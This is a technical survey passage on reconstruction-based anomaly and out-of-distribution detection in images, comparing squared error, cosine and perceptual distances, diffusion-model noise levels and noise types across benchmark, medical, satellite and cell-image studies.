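Pixel-by-pixel comparison can disagree badly with what people see. For example, an image might have black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with values 0 and 1. If a model reproduces the stripes shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel is wrong. The squared error is 1 per pixel, and the cosine similarity after subtracting the average brightness is −1. A plain grey rectangle has a squared error of only 0.25 per pixel, even though the shifted stripes look more like the original.

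Perceptual distances compare the features that a trained network computes from the two images. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, which computes a vector of features at each location in several of its layers. LPIPS rescales each vector to length 1, takes a weighted squared difference between the two images' vectors, averages over locations and adds up the layers. The weights are fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. With equal weights, the squared difference between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance, so LPIPS is essentially a weighted cosine distance on features.

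Industrial inspection often uses cosine distance on features. The standard test there is MVTec AD, which contains 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and texture, such as bottles, screws and leather. The training photographs show no defects.

Some detectors reconstruct the image and then compare features. In *CCAD* (Jin, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model reconstructs the photograph, and a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection computes features for the original and the reconstruction. The anomaly map is the sum of 1 − c over the layers at each location. *GLAD* (2024) uses features from DINO, another pretrained network. It compares each location in the test image with every location in the reconstruction and keeps the best match, then averages the highest values in the map to score the whole image. This tolerates small shifts like the one in the stripes example,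 but a normal part in the wrong place could closely match a different location in the reconstruction and go unnoticed.

Other detectors reconstruct the pretrained network's features instead of the image. *Exploring Plain ViT Reconstruction for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses cosine distance as its only training loss and as its anomaly score. This loss doesn't depend on the length of the output vectors, so squared error would be a poor score for the model. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) trains on both squared error and cosine distance but scores with cosine distance alone, multiplying the maps from different layers.

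Some detectors combine both measures in one score. *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds the length of the residual to the cosine distance at each location. *URA-Net* (2026) multiplies the squared error by the cosine distance, to cover both magnitude and direction. If an output has the right direction but half the length, its cosine distance is 0, so the product is also 0, while the sum still includes the length of the residual. But the balance in a sum depends on the scale of the features. If all features were ten times larger, the residual would be ten times longer and the cosine distance would not change, so cosine distance would make up a much smaller share of the total.

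### What happens when only the measure changes

Few papers compare squared error and cosine on the same detector, and those that do tend to change something else as well.

The clearest numbers are from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection*. Their detector reconstructs features and then has a refinement step, which mixes the original features back in wherever the reconstruction already matches them well. The aim is to reduce false alarms on normal regions. They tried different ways of measuring the match and reported AUROC on MVTec AD:

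| Measure in the refinement step | Finding defective images | Locating the defective pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Both | 0.993 | 0.978 |

The differences are tiny, but those for finding defective images are probably not just luck, because the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.0008 with both measures. All three versions used the length of the residual as the final novelty score. The experiment therefore tests the measures only in an intermediate step and doesn't show which one makes the better score.

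*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) tests MSE, MSE on vectors rescaled to length 1, and cosine distance in its detector, UniAD, using each as both the training loss and the score. All three gave similar results. The last two are the same up to a constant factor, so the test compares only two distinct options. The model was also retrained for each measure, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the loss.

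Cosine did better than squared error in *Surprised by Attention* (2026), which detects anomalies in time series. Part of its score is the cosine mismatch between an attention network's internal query vectors and a prediction of them. Replacing this cosine with squared error worsened the results. The test used only 20 series from a subset meant for tuning, and the squared-error results varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.37 depending on the metric. The finding may also not carry over to comparing an input with its reconstruction, since the method compares query vectors.

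Similar pixel-level AUROCs are weak evidence that two measures are equivalent, because defects cover a small share of the pixels. On MVTec AD, the detector from *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* has a pixel-level AUROC of 0.982, close to UniAD's 0.968. Its average precision, which depends on how many of the flagged pixels are defective, is 0.651, against 0.444 for UniAD. Replacing squared error with cosine similarity might therefore matter more than the AUROC figures suggest.

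The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice between squared error and cosine. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* also scored one trained model using different subsets of its four feature layers. The pixel-level AUROC was 0.893 with the lowest layer alone, 0.964 with the best single layer and 0.982 with all four. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) provides similar evidence for medical images. It compared several distance functions, including plain pixel differences and a perceptual distance, using one autoencoder architecture. The choice had a large effect on detection, and which function worked well depended on the kind of abnormality in the data set.

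## How well do reconstruction scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images?

Reconstruction scores can separate familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly when the two look nothing alike, but they often do little better than guessing when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers train a model on one image collection, score held-out images from that collection alongside images from another, and compute the AUROC.

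### Reconstructing from a hundred noise levels

Changing an autoencoder's bottleneck means retraining the network, and a setting that suits one pair of image collections may not suit another. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found this with an autoencoder whose decoder works only from a memory of stored patterns. A deeper network with a larger memory raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 when clothing was familiar and handwritten digits were novel, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 when house numbers were familiar and CIFAR-10 photographs were novel.

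A diffusion model's bottleneck is the added noise, so one trained model can be used with any number of bottlenecks, each set by a different amount of noise. Graham and colleagues train a diffusion model on familiar images only, then make 100 noisy copies of each test image at evenly spaced noise steps, from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. They run the reverse process from each copy to get a clean reconstruction. Comparing each reconstruction with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the previous section, gives 200 numbers per image.

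Adding these numbers would not work well, because errors are much larger at high noise than at low noise and the two measures have different scales. The detector therefore converts each number to a *z-score* by subtracting its mean over a validation set of familiar images and dividing by its standard deviation over the same set. The novelty score is the average of all 200 z-scores.

Suppose that at one noise level familiar images have an average LPIPS of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an average squared error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A test image with an LPIPS of 0.16 and a squared error of 0.006 gets z-scores of 3 for LPIPS and −1 for squared error. Their average is 1, so this noise level still counts as evidence that the image is unfamiliar, even though its squared error is below the familiar average.

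The paper also evaluates two standard anomaly detectors, a one-class support vector machine and a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the 200 numbers. The plain average matched or beat both on every pair of collections. The detectors seem to have overfitted the noisier measurements.

The method is slow, taking 5,050 network evaluations per image even with a fast sampler that needs only 100 steps for the whole reverse process. It reconstructs the image from each of 100 starting levels, using one evaluation for the first level, two for the second, and so on up to 100. Using only every fourth starting level cuts the total to 1,225 evaluations and lowers the AUROC by just 0.006 on average.

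### Results on small images

The main tests used four collections: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, the CelebA faces and the SVHN house numbers. For each model, the novel images came from other collections or were flipped copies of the familiar test images, making 15 pairs. The table gives the AUROC for ten of them. The autoencoder uses squared error.

| Familiar | Novel | Autoencoder | Diffusion, squared error only | Diffusion, LPIPS only | Diffusion, both |
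|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | flipped top to bottom | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 | mirrored left to right | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | flipped top to bottom | 0.532 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
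| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | mirrored left to right | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

In the first row, an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers lower errors than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 97% of comparisons, while the diffusion method correctly scored the house numbers as more novel in about 98%. The diffusion method had the best average rank over the 15 pairs. The second-best method, which fits a density to several statistics of a Glow model, did better than the diffusion method on only two pairs.

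Most of the improvement on house numbers comes from LPIPS. With squared error alone, the diffusion method scored only 0.402, even with a hundred noise levels. LPIPS takes its features from a pretrained classifier, here AlexNet, so the detector relies on information about images that was not learned from the familiar collection. The diffusion model itself may therefore contribute less to the 0.979 score than the headline comparison suggests.

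LPIPS can also fail. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and faces as the novel data, it did no better than chance, while squared error scored 0.703. The combined score was 0.685, below the plain autoencoder's 0.753. Over all 15 pairs, the combination beat both single measures nine times and was never more than 0.018 behind the better one. The combination is therefore a sensible default when we don't know what the novel images will look like, though if we do know, we can often pick a simpler score that works as well.

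A mirrored photograph of a truck is about as plausible as the original, so mirrored CIFAR-10 images come from almost the same distribution as ordinary ones. We should therefore expect an AUROC near 0.5, and the measured 0.505 is little evidence of how good the detector is. Mirrored house numbers are a fairer test, because they contain backward 2s, 3s and 7s that never occur in the training data. The detector did poorly on these, with an AUROC of 0.616, although some digits, such as 0 and 8, look nearly the same when mirrored. Upside-down faces were much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.933.

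### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

A detector can also reconstruct features instead of pixels. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took its activations at five stages, averaged each stage's activations over the image, and rescaled each resulting vector to mean 0 and variance 1. Together, the five vectors contain 720 numbers per image. They then trained a small diffusion model to remove noise from these vectors, using only familiar images. To score a new image, the detector adds noise to its 720 numbers, denoises them, and compares the result with the original vector.

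With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the feature-based method had an average AUROC over seven novel collections of 0.997 with cosine similarity and 0.988 with squared error. The pixel-based method of Graham and colleagues averaged 0.782 on the same collections. It scored 0.973 on house numbers, but 0.682 on photographs of rooms and buildings and 0.359 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The feature-based method was also faster, processing about 1,000 images per second against 11, because its denoiser handles 720 numbers instead of a whole image.

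Good features alone don't explain the result. When Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with an autoencoder on the same features, the average AUROC fell to 0.812, and it was only 0.577 on house numbers.

The experiment also compares squared error with cosine similarity, since both scores came from a single trained model. With CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of 100 kinds of object, as the familiar data, the average over six novel collections was 0.972 for cosine similarity and 0.864 for squared error. On one collection of scenes, the figures were 0.944 and 0.720. Some of the gain may come from giving the earlier stages more weight. The last stage supplies 448 of the 720 coordinates (about 62%) in the squared error, whereas the cosine score is the plain average of the five stages' similarities. Computing a squared error for each stage and averaging the five would separate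 the effect of this weighting from that of cosine similarity itself.

The novel datasets in these comparisons contained house numbers, scenes, textures, digits, letters and clothing, all of which look very different from CIFAR's photographs of single objects. The average of 0.997 on them doesn't measure how well the method would detect novel images that resemble CIFAR's.

### Near-OOD images and broader training data

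Javid and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison, which included similar-looking collections. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the familiar data, with the other three as novel data, and tested each of the 12 resulting pairs on 500 familiar and 500 novel images. The method of Graham and colleagues averaged 0.817, third out of 13 detectors. The two detectors that scored higher, at 0.838 and 0.897, both use signals from the denoiser other than reconstruction error. Squared error alone, as Javid and colleagues implemented it, averaged 0.704.

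The comparison also included LMD (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which hides part of an image, fills the gap with a diffusion model, and compares the result with the original. LMD averaged 0.771 and needed 10,000 network evaluations per image, which took 191 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor handling one image at a time. The study lists 350 evaluations and 3.6 seconds for the method of Graham and colleagues. The original design of that method used 5,050 evaluations, so the version in the comparison presumably used fewer reconstructions or fewer steps.

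The scores behind these averages differ widely between pairs. The table shows some of these differences, along with further tests from the same paper. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object, and ImageNet-64 is a 64-by-64-pixel version of the much larger ImageNet collection.

| Familiar | Novel | Graham and colleagues | LMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 |
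| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.457 | 0.558 |
| ImageNet-64 | SVHN | 0.208 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-64 | textures | 0.570 | 0.486 |

When the familiar collection is narrow and the novel images are obviously different, as with faces and house numbers, the AUROC is close to 1. The four pairs that match one CIFAR collection with the other or with TinyImageNet are near-OOD, because all the images are small photographs of objects and only the kinds of object differ. On those pairs, the method of Graham and colleagues averaged 0.527 and LMD averaged 0.580. With 500 familiar and 500 novel images, an AUROC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.018, so 0.462 is at best a weak sign of inversion. In practice,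 the detector cannot tell CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images it trained on.

One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share most of the visual features a denoiser learns to restore. A model that has learned to restore fur, wheels and sky from CIFAR-10's cats and trucks can also restore them in CIFAR-100's leopards and buses. Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the object is of a new kind.

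Graham's method also failed on images very different from the training data when that data was broad. It scored 0.944 at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10, 0.870 from CIFAR-100 and 0.208 from ImageNet-64. This fits Pomerleau's remark that reconstruction worked for his vehicle because the network was small and its training narrow. But the ImageNet test also used larger images and a different diffusion model, so breadth may not be the cause. LMD did best on ImageNet-64, scoring 0.821, 0.748 and 0.901 on the same three cases. With a model trained on 256-by-256 photographs of human faces, though, LMD got only 0.485 on animal faces and 0.552 on microscope images. Microscope images look very different from portraits, so a large visual difference doesn't guarantee a high score.

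### Medical scans, satellite images and blood cells

Benchmarks made from unrelated collections can be much easier than the problems a detector meets in use. Graham and colleagues also tested their method on six kinds of medical image, including hand X-rays, chest CT scans and breast MRI, training on one kind and treating the other five as novel. The lowest AUROC was 0.993, but a plain autoencoder got between 0.895 and 0.997 on the same tests, so these kinds of image were not very hard to tell apart.

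Three studies of specific applications are more informative, because they include the subtler changes that users would want to catch.

*Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2023) adapts the multi-level method to three-dimensional CT scans of the head. Each scan has more than six million values, too many for an ordinary diffusion model, so another network compresses the scan first. The diffusion model reconstructs the compressed version from 50 noise levels, and a decoder turns each result back into a full scan. The detector compares each reconstructed scan with the original by squared error and LPIPS, and averages the z-scores as before.

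The models trained on 614 head scans. The familiar test scans were 47 head scans from a different source, a realistic choice because a useful detector should accept an ordinary scan from another hospital. With the usual eightfold compression along each axis, the AUROC was 1.00 for all ten kinds of unfamiliar scan, which showed other body parts or used other scan types.

The researchers also altered the 47 head scans in 14 ways that imitate errors in scanning or processing. The AUROC was again 1.00 for 11 of these alterations, including missing skulls, wrong background values and scans flipped front to back. It was 0.946 for missing slices at the top of the head. The two failures were faint noise, at 0.593, and scans mirrored left to right, at 0.612. Heads are nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored one is easy to reconstruct. Faint noise may be harmless, but a mirrored scan could lead a doctor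 to look for a stroke on the wrong side of the brain.

A model with lighter compression did much worse on dark images. It scored 0.035 on hippocampus scans and 0.003 on head scans with all values reduced to 1% of normal. Both kinds of scan contain many nearly black areas, which the model could rebuild with little error at many noise levels.

**Satellite images.** Le Bellier and Audebert began with a simple task, finding cloudy images with a diffusion model trained on cloud-free ones. Reconstruction error got an AUROC of 0.851, slightly below the 0.883 from the image's average brightness alone. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of clear images, reconstruction error missed 29% of the cloudy ones, while brightness missed 42%.

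Their harder tests used images of parts of Germany and Louisiana from before and after floods, with models trained only on the earlier images. How well the scores picked out the post-flood images depended heavily on the error measure. With one denoising step, squared error got 0.288 in Germany and 0.422 in Louisiana, so the later images usually scored as more normal than the earlier ones. LPIPS got 0.745 and 0.909. A plain autoencoder got below 0.3 in both places with either measure.

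The deterministic method that follows a differential equation to a noisy image and back gave the best results on floods. With LPIPS, it reached 0.879 and 0.945 on the same task. It also did best at separating images with visible flooding from those without, reaching 0.836 and 0.869 with squared error. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that images from before and after the flood differ in their overall look, while flooding itself is a local change.

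Neither version reliably detected images from the other region. The deterministic method scored between 0.412 and 0.683, depending on the region and the measure. One-step denoising with squared error scored 0.863 for the model trained on Germany but 0.335 for the one trained on Louisiana. The researchers chose the noise level with a validation set, and the best level depended on both the task and the measure. So there would be no obvious setting for a single detector of floods, clouds and unfamiliar regions.

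*Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tests the detection of abnormal cells in microscope images of bone marrow and blood. This is a near-OOD problem because an abnormal cell may differ from a normal one only in the shape or relative size of its nucleus. The standard method adds noise up to one intermediate level, runs the reverse process and measures squared error. After training on about 10,000 normal cells per data set, it got an AUROC of 0.633 on bone marrow and 0.694 on blood.

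The study found that rotating or flipping a cell image changes its score, although orientation has no medical meaning. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged the scores of all eight rotations and reflections of each cell, transforming the added noise along with the image. On bone marrow, this raised the AUROC to 0.684, a statistically significant gain. On blood, a network with the same symmetry built in had the highest AUROC, 0.720, but its lead over the strongest competing method, at 0.709, could have been due to chance.

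Scores with a low AUROC can still be useful for deciding which cells to review first. The bone marrow test set had 396 abnormal cells among 8,269. Picking 400 cells at random would find about 19 abnormal ones. The 400 cells with the highest standard scores included 57, and averaging scores over rotations and reflections raised that to 78. Reviewing only those 400 would still miss about four-fifths of the abnormal cells.

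## How does noise change the scores?

A detector built on a denoiser adds noise to its input as a bottleneck. The designer chooses how much noise to add, and that amount determines which kinds of novelty the detector can find. Test inputs can also be noisy already, for example because of a worn sensor. Most of that noise ends up in the residual, which makes familiar inputs look novel and real novelty harder to detect.

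### Turning up the detector's own noise

In the two-axis example, the familiar points form a long thin cloud, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and the detector's noise had a variance σ² of 0.01. The same formula gives the expected scores at higher noise levels:

| Point | Position | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average familiar point | | 0.018 | 0.84 | 3.89 |
| (2, 0) | typical | 0.016 | 0.80 | 3.85 |
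| (0, 2) | 10 standard deviations out, across the cloud | 0.176 | 4.34 | 4.14 |
| (20, 0) | 10 standard deviations out, along the cloud | 0.019 | 16.6 | 370 |
| (0, 0.8) | 4 standard deviations out, across the cloud | 0.042 | 1.23 | 0.79 |

The novel point (0, 2) scores about 10.8 times as high as the typical point (2, 0) at the lowest noise level, 5.4 times as high at the middle one and only 1.08 times as high at the highest, where σ² = 100. At that level, the denoiser keeps less than 4% of the first coordinate and almost nothing of the second. Its output is close to the mean for all of these points except (20, 0), so the score is roughly the squared distance from the mean. Both (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at distance 2, so their scores are nearly equal. About 30% of familiar points would score higher than (0, 2), so the detector can no longer reliably identify it as novel.

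The point (20, 0) shows the opposite pattern. At σ² = 0.01 it is almost undetectable, because about a fifth of familiar points score higher. At σ² = 1 its score is twenty times the familiar average.

Setting σ² = 1 catches both points but misses smaller departures across the cloud, such as (0, 0.8). At σ² = 0.01, only about 6 familiar points in 100,000 score higher than this one. At σ² = 1, about 6 in 100 do, because ordinary variation along the wide axis adds to the score and masks the difference. So no single noise level suits every kind of novelty, even with only two axes.

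### How much of the input survives

The tightness of the bottleneck depends on both σ and the size of the input. A more useful measure than σ alone is therefore the cosine similarity between the input x and its noisy copy y = x + n, where each of the d coordinates of n has variance σ².

The dot product of x and y is |x|² + x · n. The second term averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ|x|, which is small next to |x|² if x is much longer than σ. The squared length of y is |x|² + 2x · n + |n|², and |n|² is close to dσ² when d is large. Dropping the small terms gives

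cos(x, y) ≈ |x|² / (|x| √(|x|² + dσ²)) = 1 / √(1 + dσ²/|x|²).

If the input has unit power (its squared coordinates average 1), then |x|² = d and the cosine is 1/√(1 + σ²), which is 0.89 at σ = 0.5, 0.71 at σ = 1 and 0.32 at σ = 3. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the cosine at σ = 1 varies by only about 0.008 between noise draws. Diffusion models usually shrink the input before adding noise, but rescaling y does not change the cosine.

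A network that only copied its noisy input would get these values for familiar and novel inputs alike. A useful denoiser should do better on familiar inputs. Suppose familiar images vary around zero, equally in 50 of the 3,072 directions and not at all in the others. The ideal denoiser removes the noise in the other 3,022 directions, which at σ = 1 raises the cosine for a familiar image of unit power from 0.71 to 0.99. If a novel image of the same power has only a quarter of its squared length in those 50 directions, the denoiser removes the rest of the image along with the noise, and the cosine is about 0.48. At σ = 3 the cosines are 0.93 for the familiar image and 0.40 for the novel one.

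The formula also shows that the same σ is a tighter bottleneck for a faint input than for a strong one. At σ = 1, an image with half the usual length has a cosine of 0.45 with its noisy copy, and an image with twice the usual length has 0.89. Rescaling every input to the same length avoids this, but the detector then can't detect inputs that are unusual only in their length.

### Very strong noise

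As σ grows, all the training examples become about equally likely to have produced the noisy input, so the posterior mean approaches the mean of the training data. The squared error then approaches the squared distance between the input and that mean, which can be computed without a denoiser. Scores become harder to tell apart because very different inputs can be about equally far from the mean.

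Other ways of destroying information have a similar effect. In *The model is the message*, Scharf (2025) trained small autoencoders to fill in photographs of the Martian surface after blanking out random pixels. As the share of blank pixels rose from 50% to 99%, the average pixel error on unseen parts of the same scene rose only from about 3% to about 5% of the full range of pixel values. Scharf's explanation is that with little input left, the network outputs values close to the training average, and most pixels are never far from that.

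Scharf also gave the networks a photograph of a sunflower. With no pixels blanked out, a network trained on intact images kept most of the flower's shapes but gave it the colours of Martian ground. With 98% of the pixels blanked out, the shapes were badly distorted too. This is only one picture, but it shows that the less of the input gets through the bottleneck, the more the output comes from the training data.

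If a diffusion model runs the whole reverse process, its output stays sharp but depends less on the input as σ grows. Graham and colleagues found that on 32 by 32 pixel images, outputs of runs started above about step 700 of 1,000 looked more like freshly generated images than reconstructions. Once the output is effectively a random training-like image, its average squared distance from the input is the squared distance from the input to the training mean plus a constant, the total variance of the training data. Ranking inputs by their average score therefore gives the same order as using the posterior mean, but the random choice of image makes individual scores noisier.

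### Averaging over noise draws

Each noise draw gives a different score for the same input. For (2, 0) at σ² = 0.01, the expected score is 0.016, but the score from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Averaging the scores from m independent draws divides the standard deviation by √m, so 100 draws reduce it to about 0.0017.

Taking more draws cannot remove the overlap between familiar and novel inputs themselves. At σ² = 0.01, about a fifth of familiar points score higher than (20, 0) even after infinitely many draws.

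A detector that runs the full reverse process can average the reconstructions instead of the scores. On familiar inputs, the average of m ideal reconstructions has 1 + 1/m times the squared error of the posterior mean, so averaging five runs instead of using one cuts the excess over the posterior mean's error from 100% to 20%. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues suggested this averaging in *AnoDDPM* (2022).

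Averaging scores does not always help. When Chatterjee and colleagues averaged the scores of rotated and reflected images of bone-marrow cells, with fresh noise for each view, the AUROC was 0.613, compared with 0.633 for a single view, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Averaging helped on these cells only when they transformed the noise along with the image. On blood cells, both ways of averaging did slightly worse than a single view.

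### What happens when researchers sweep the noise level

AnoDDPM is the best-known detector that uses a single noise level. Wyatt and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 MRI scans of healthy brains. To find a tumour, the detector adds noise up to step 250 of 1,000, runs the reverse process from there, and marks the pixels where the squared error exceeds 0.5. With the usual linear schedule, step 250 corresponds to a σ of about 0.95 relative to the unshrunk input, or a cosine of about 0.72 between the clean and noised images if the clean image has unit power.

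They chose step 250 by trying different steps on their own data set, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic. When they plotted accuracy against the noise step for two patients with large tumours, the best step was very different for each, so tumour size alone doesn't determine the right noise level.

Graham and colleagues tested the same idea on whole images, with squared error and ordinary Gaussian noise. Moving from step 250 to step 500 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.510 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and house numbers were novel, but lowered it from 0.904 to 0.748 when the roles were reversed.

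Their own detector averages z-scores over 100 levels, which avoids the choice. They also tested what happens when it uses only the lower levels:

| Familiar | Novel | All steps | Up to step 400 | Up to step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.685 | 0.505 | 0.456 |
| House numbers | the same, upside down | 0.582 | 0.636 | 0.627 |

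The detector needs the higher noise levels to tell digits from clothing and faces from CIFAR photographs. For upside-down house numbers, including those levels only makes detection worse. On average over all 15 pairs, no lower maximum noise level beat using every level, so averaging scores across all levels is a reasonable choice when the kind of novelty is unknown.

Running more denoising steps is different from adding noise levels, and it can make detection worse. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much of an anomaly survives reconstruction by pasting 395 artificial defects onto normal photographs from MVTec AD. The detector, DeCo-Diff, starts from a compressed copy of the photograph and moves through five noise settings, from high to low. At the highest setting, the denoiser erased much of the defect but also some normal detail, such as the grain of a particular piece of wood, keeping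 34% of the defect and 84% of the normal detail. At the lowest, it kept nearly all of both, 95% and 99%.

Each step of a deterministic sampler mixes the current state with the denoiser's prediction. If a step lowers the noise level by a fifth, the next state is 80% current state and 20% prediction. So if the current state contains the whole defect and the prediction keeps 34% of it, the next state contains 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.34, or about 87%. Even if the prediction removed the defect completely, the next state would still contain 80% of it. The final image keeps 34% of the defect after a single step from the highest setting, but 58% after five steps. For real defects, the figures were 59% after one step and 79% after five.

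Using one step also erases more normal detail, so it does not always improve detection. Switching from five steps to one lowered pixel-level average precision by 22 points (on a scale of 100) on both carpet and leather, whose textures are hard to predict, and raised it by 3 points on metal grids. When Zhang used the correct answers to pick the best number of steps for each of the 15 kinds of object, average precision rose only from 0.768 to 0.774, so even perfect tuning would have gained very little on this benchmark.

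*OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), which looks for brain injuries in MRI scans of newborns, adds noise to the original scan separately at each level, so errors can't accumulate from one level to the next. It then sums the mismatches over the levels. This located the injuries substantially better than comparing the scan with one final reconstruction.

Picking the best noise level from a sweep usually requires examples of the novel inputs. *SCOPED* (2025), a diffusion-based detector that uses the slope and curvature of the log density instead of reconstruction error, picks its levels using only familiar data. For images, it uses step 1, which preserves fine detail, and step 300, which suppresses some of it, then takes the larger of the two anomaly scores.

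In the two-axis example, taking the larger of the standardised scores at σ² = 0.01 and σ² = 1 would catch all three novel points, but it would also give each familiar input two chances to cause a false alarm.

### Changing the type of noise

White Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, damages fine detail much more than large shapes. Averaging the noise over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels makes it 32 times smaller. Even at σ = 1, the average brightness of a tumour that size therefore changes by only about 0.03, and the denoiser can rebuild the tumour from that average. As the noise gets stronger, it would destroy the rest of the brain image before it hid the tumour. Wyatt and colleagues found that with white noise at step 750, the model generated a completely different brain.

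They replaced white noise with *simplex noise*, a smooth random pattern that computer-graphics programs use to generate things like landscapes. They added together patterns at six scales, from coarse to fine, so that the noise disturbs large shapes as well as detail. The test set was 22 brain scans with tumours. The overlap between marked and true tumour areas, measured by the Dice coefficient (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was 0.383 with simplex noise and 0.009 with white noise. Some of that gap may come from using the same fixed threshold for both. The pixel-level AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.863 with simplex noise and 0.601 with white noise.

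Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, tried a simpler fix. They drew Gaussian noise on a grid of 16 by 16 points and stretched it to the size of the image, which gives soft blobs of noise. They compared this coarse noise with white and simplex noise on MRI scans with tumours and CT scans with bleeding, strokes or tumours. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for individual pixels:

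| Model | Scans | White | Simplex | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | MRI | 0.325 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| Denoising autoencoder | CT | 0.233 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| Diffusion, from step 250 | MRI | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.653 |
| Diffusion, from step 250 | CT | 0.312 | 0.623 | 0.573 |

The type of noise made a bigger difference than the type of model. The denoising autoencoder had the best results, though it receives no added noise at test time. Its training noise determines what the network learns to remove, and the network then treats a tumour much like a patch of noise. However, marking bright pixels in one type of MRI scan, with no training, scored 0.798, which is close to the best autoencoder and better than every diffusion result in the table.

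The coarseness of the noise mattered a lot in these experiments, and more than its strength. Noise drawn separately for each pixel and noise that shifted the whole image both did badly. Kascenas and colleagues also added bright artificial spheres to CT scans, with diameters from 5 to 50 millimetres, and the same coarseness worked best at every size. This is encouraging because the size of an anomaly isn't known in advance. But both data sets show heads at similar resolutions, so the same coarseness may not work best for other organs.

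Structured noise can make detection worse. Graham and colleagues found that simplex noise made AnoDDPM worse at telling one image collection from another. In the blood-cell study, Chatterjee and colleagues tested another diffusion detector, THOR, with both kinds of noise. On bone marrow, its AUROC was 0.541 with Gaussian noise and 0.404 with simplex noise. The abnormalities there are small, so noise designed to remove large lesions is probably a poor fit.

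The best noise level also depends on the type of noise. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), simplex noise worked best at step 50, with an AUROC of 0.708, whereas Gaussian noise did better from step 250 up, reaching 0.638. At step 50, simplex noise reconstructed healthy scans much worse than Gaussian noise but still detected anomalies better. Good reconstruction of familiar inputs is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing the noise.

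*Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that the usual derivation of diffusion models relies on Gaussian noise and may not apply to simplex noise. Tweedie's formula also relies on Gaussian noise, so with simplex noise we can't interpret the denoiser's correction as the slope of the log density. The network still learns to remove the noise, but we have less theory to predict how it treats an unfamiliar input.

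The training noise should match the noise at test time, whatever its type. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared models trained with Gaussian noise on only some of the values with a model trained with noise on every value. The model trained with noise on every value worked best when the detector added noise to the test series in the usual way. The paper also varied the maximum noise level, measured as the variance added per step, from 0.001 to 0.1 and found an optimum.

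### Noise that is already in the input

Suppose the sensor adds noise before the input reaches the detector. In the two-axis example with σ² = 0.01, sensor noise with a variance of 0.01 per coordinate raises the average familiar score only from 0.0180 to 0.0184, because the denoiser tolerates small shifts along both axes.

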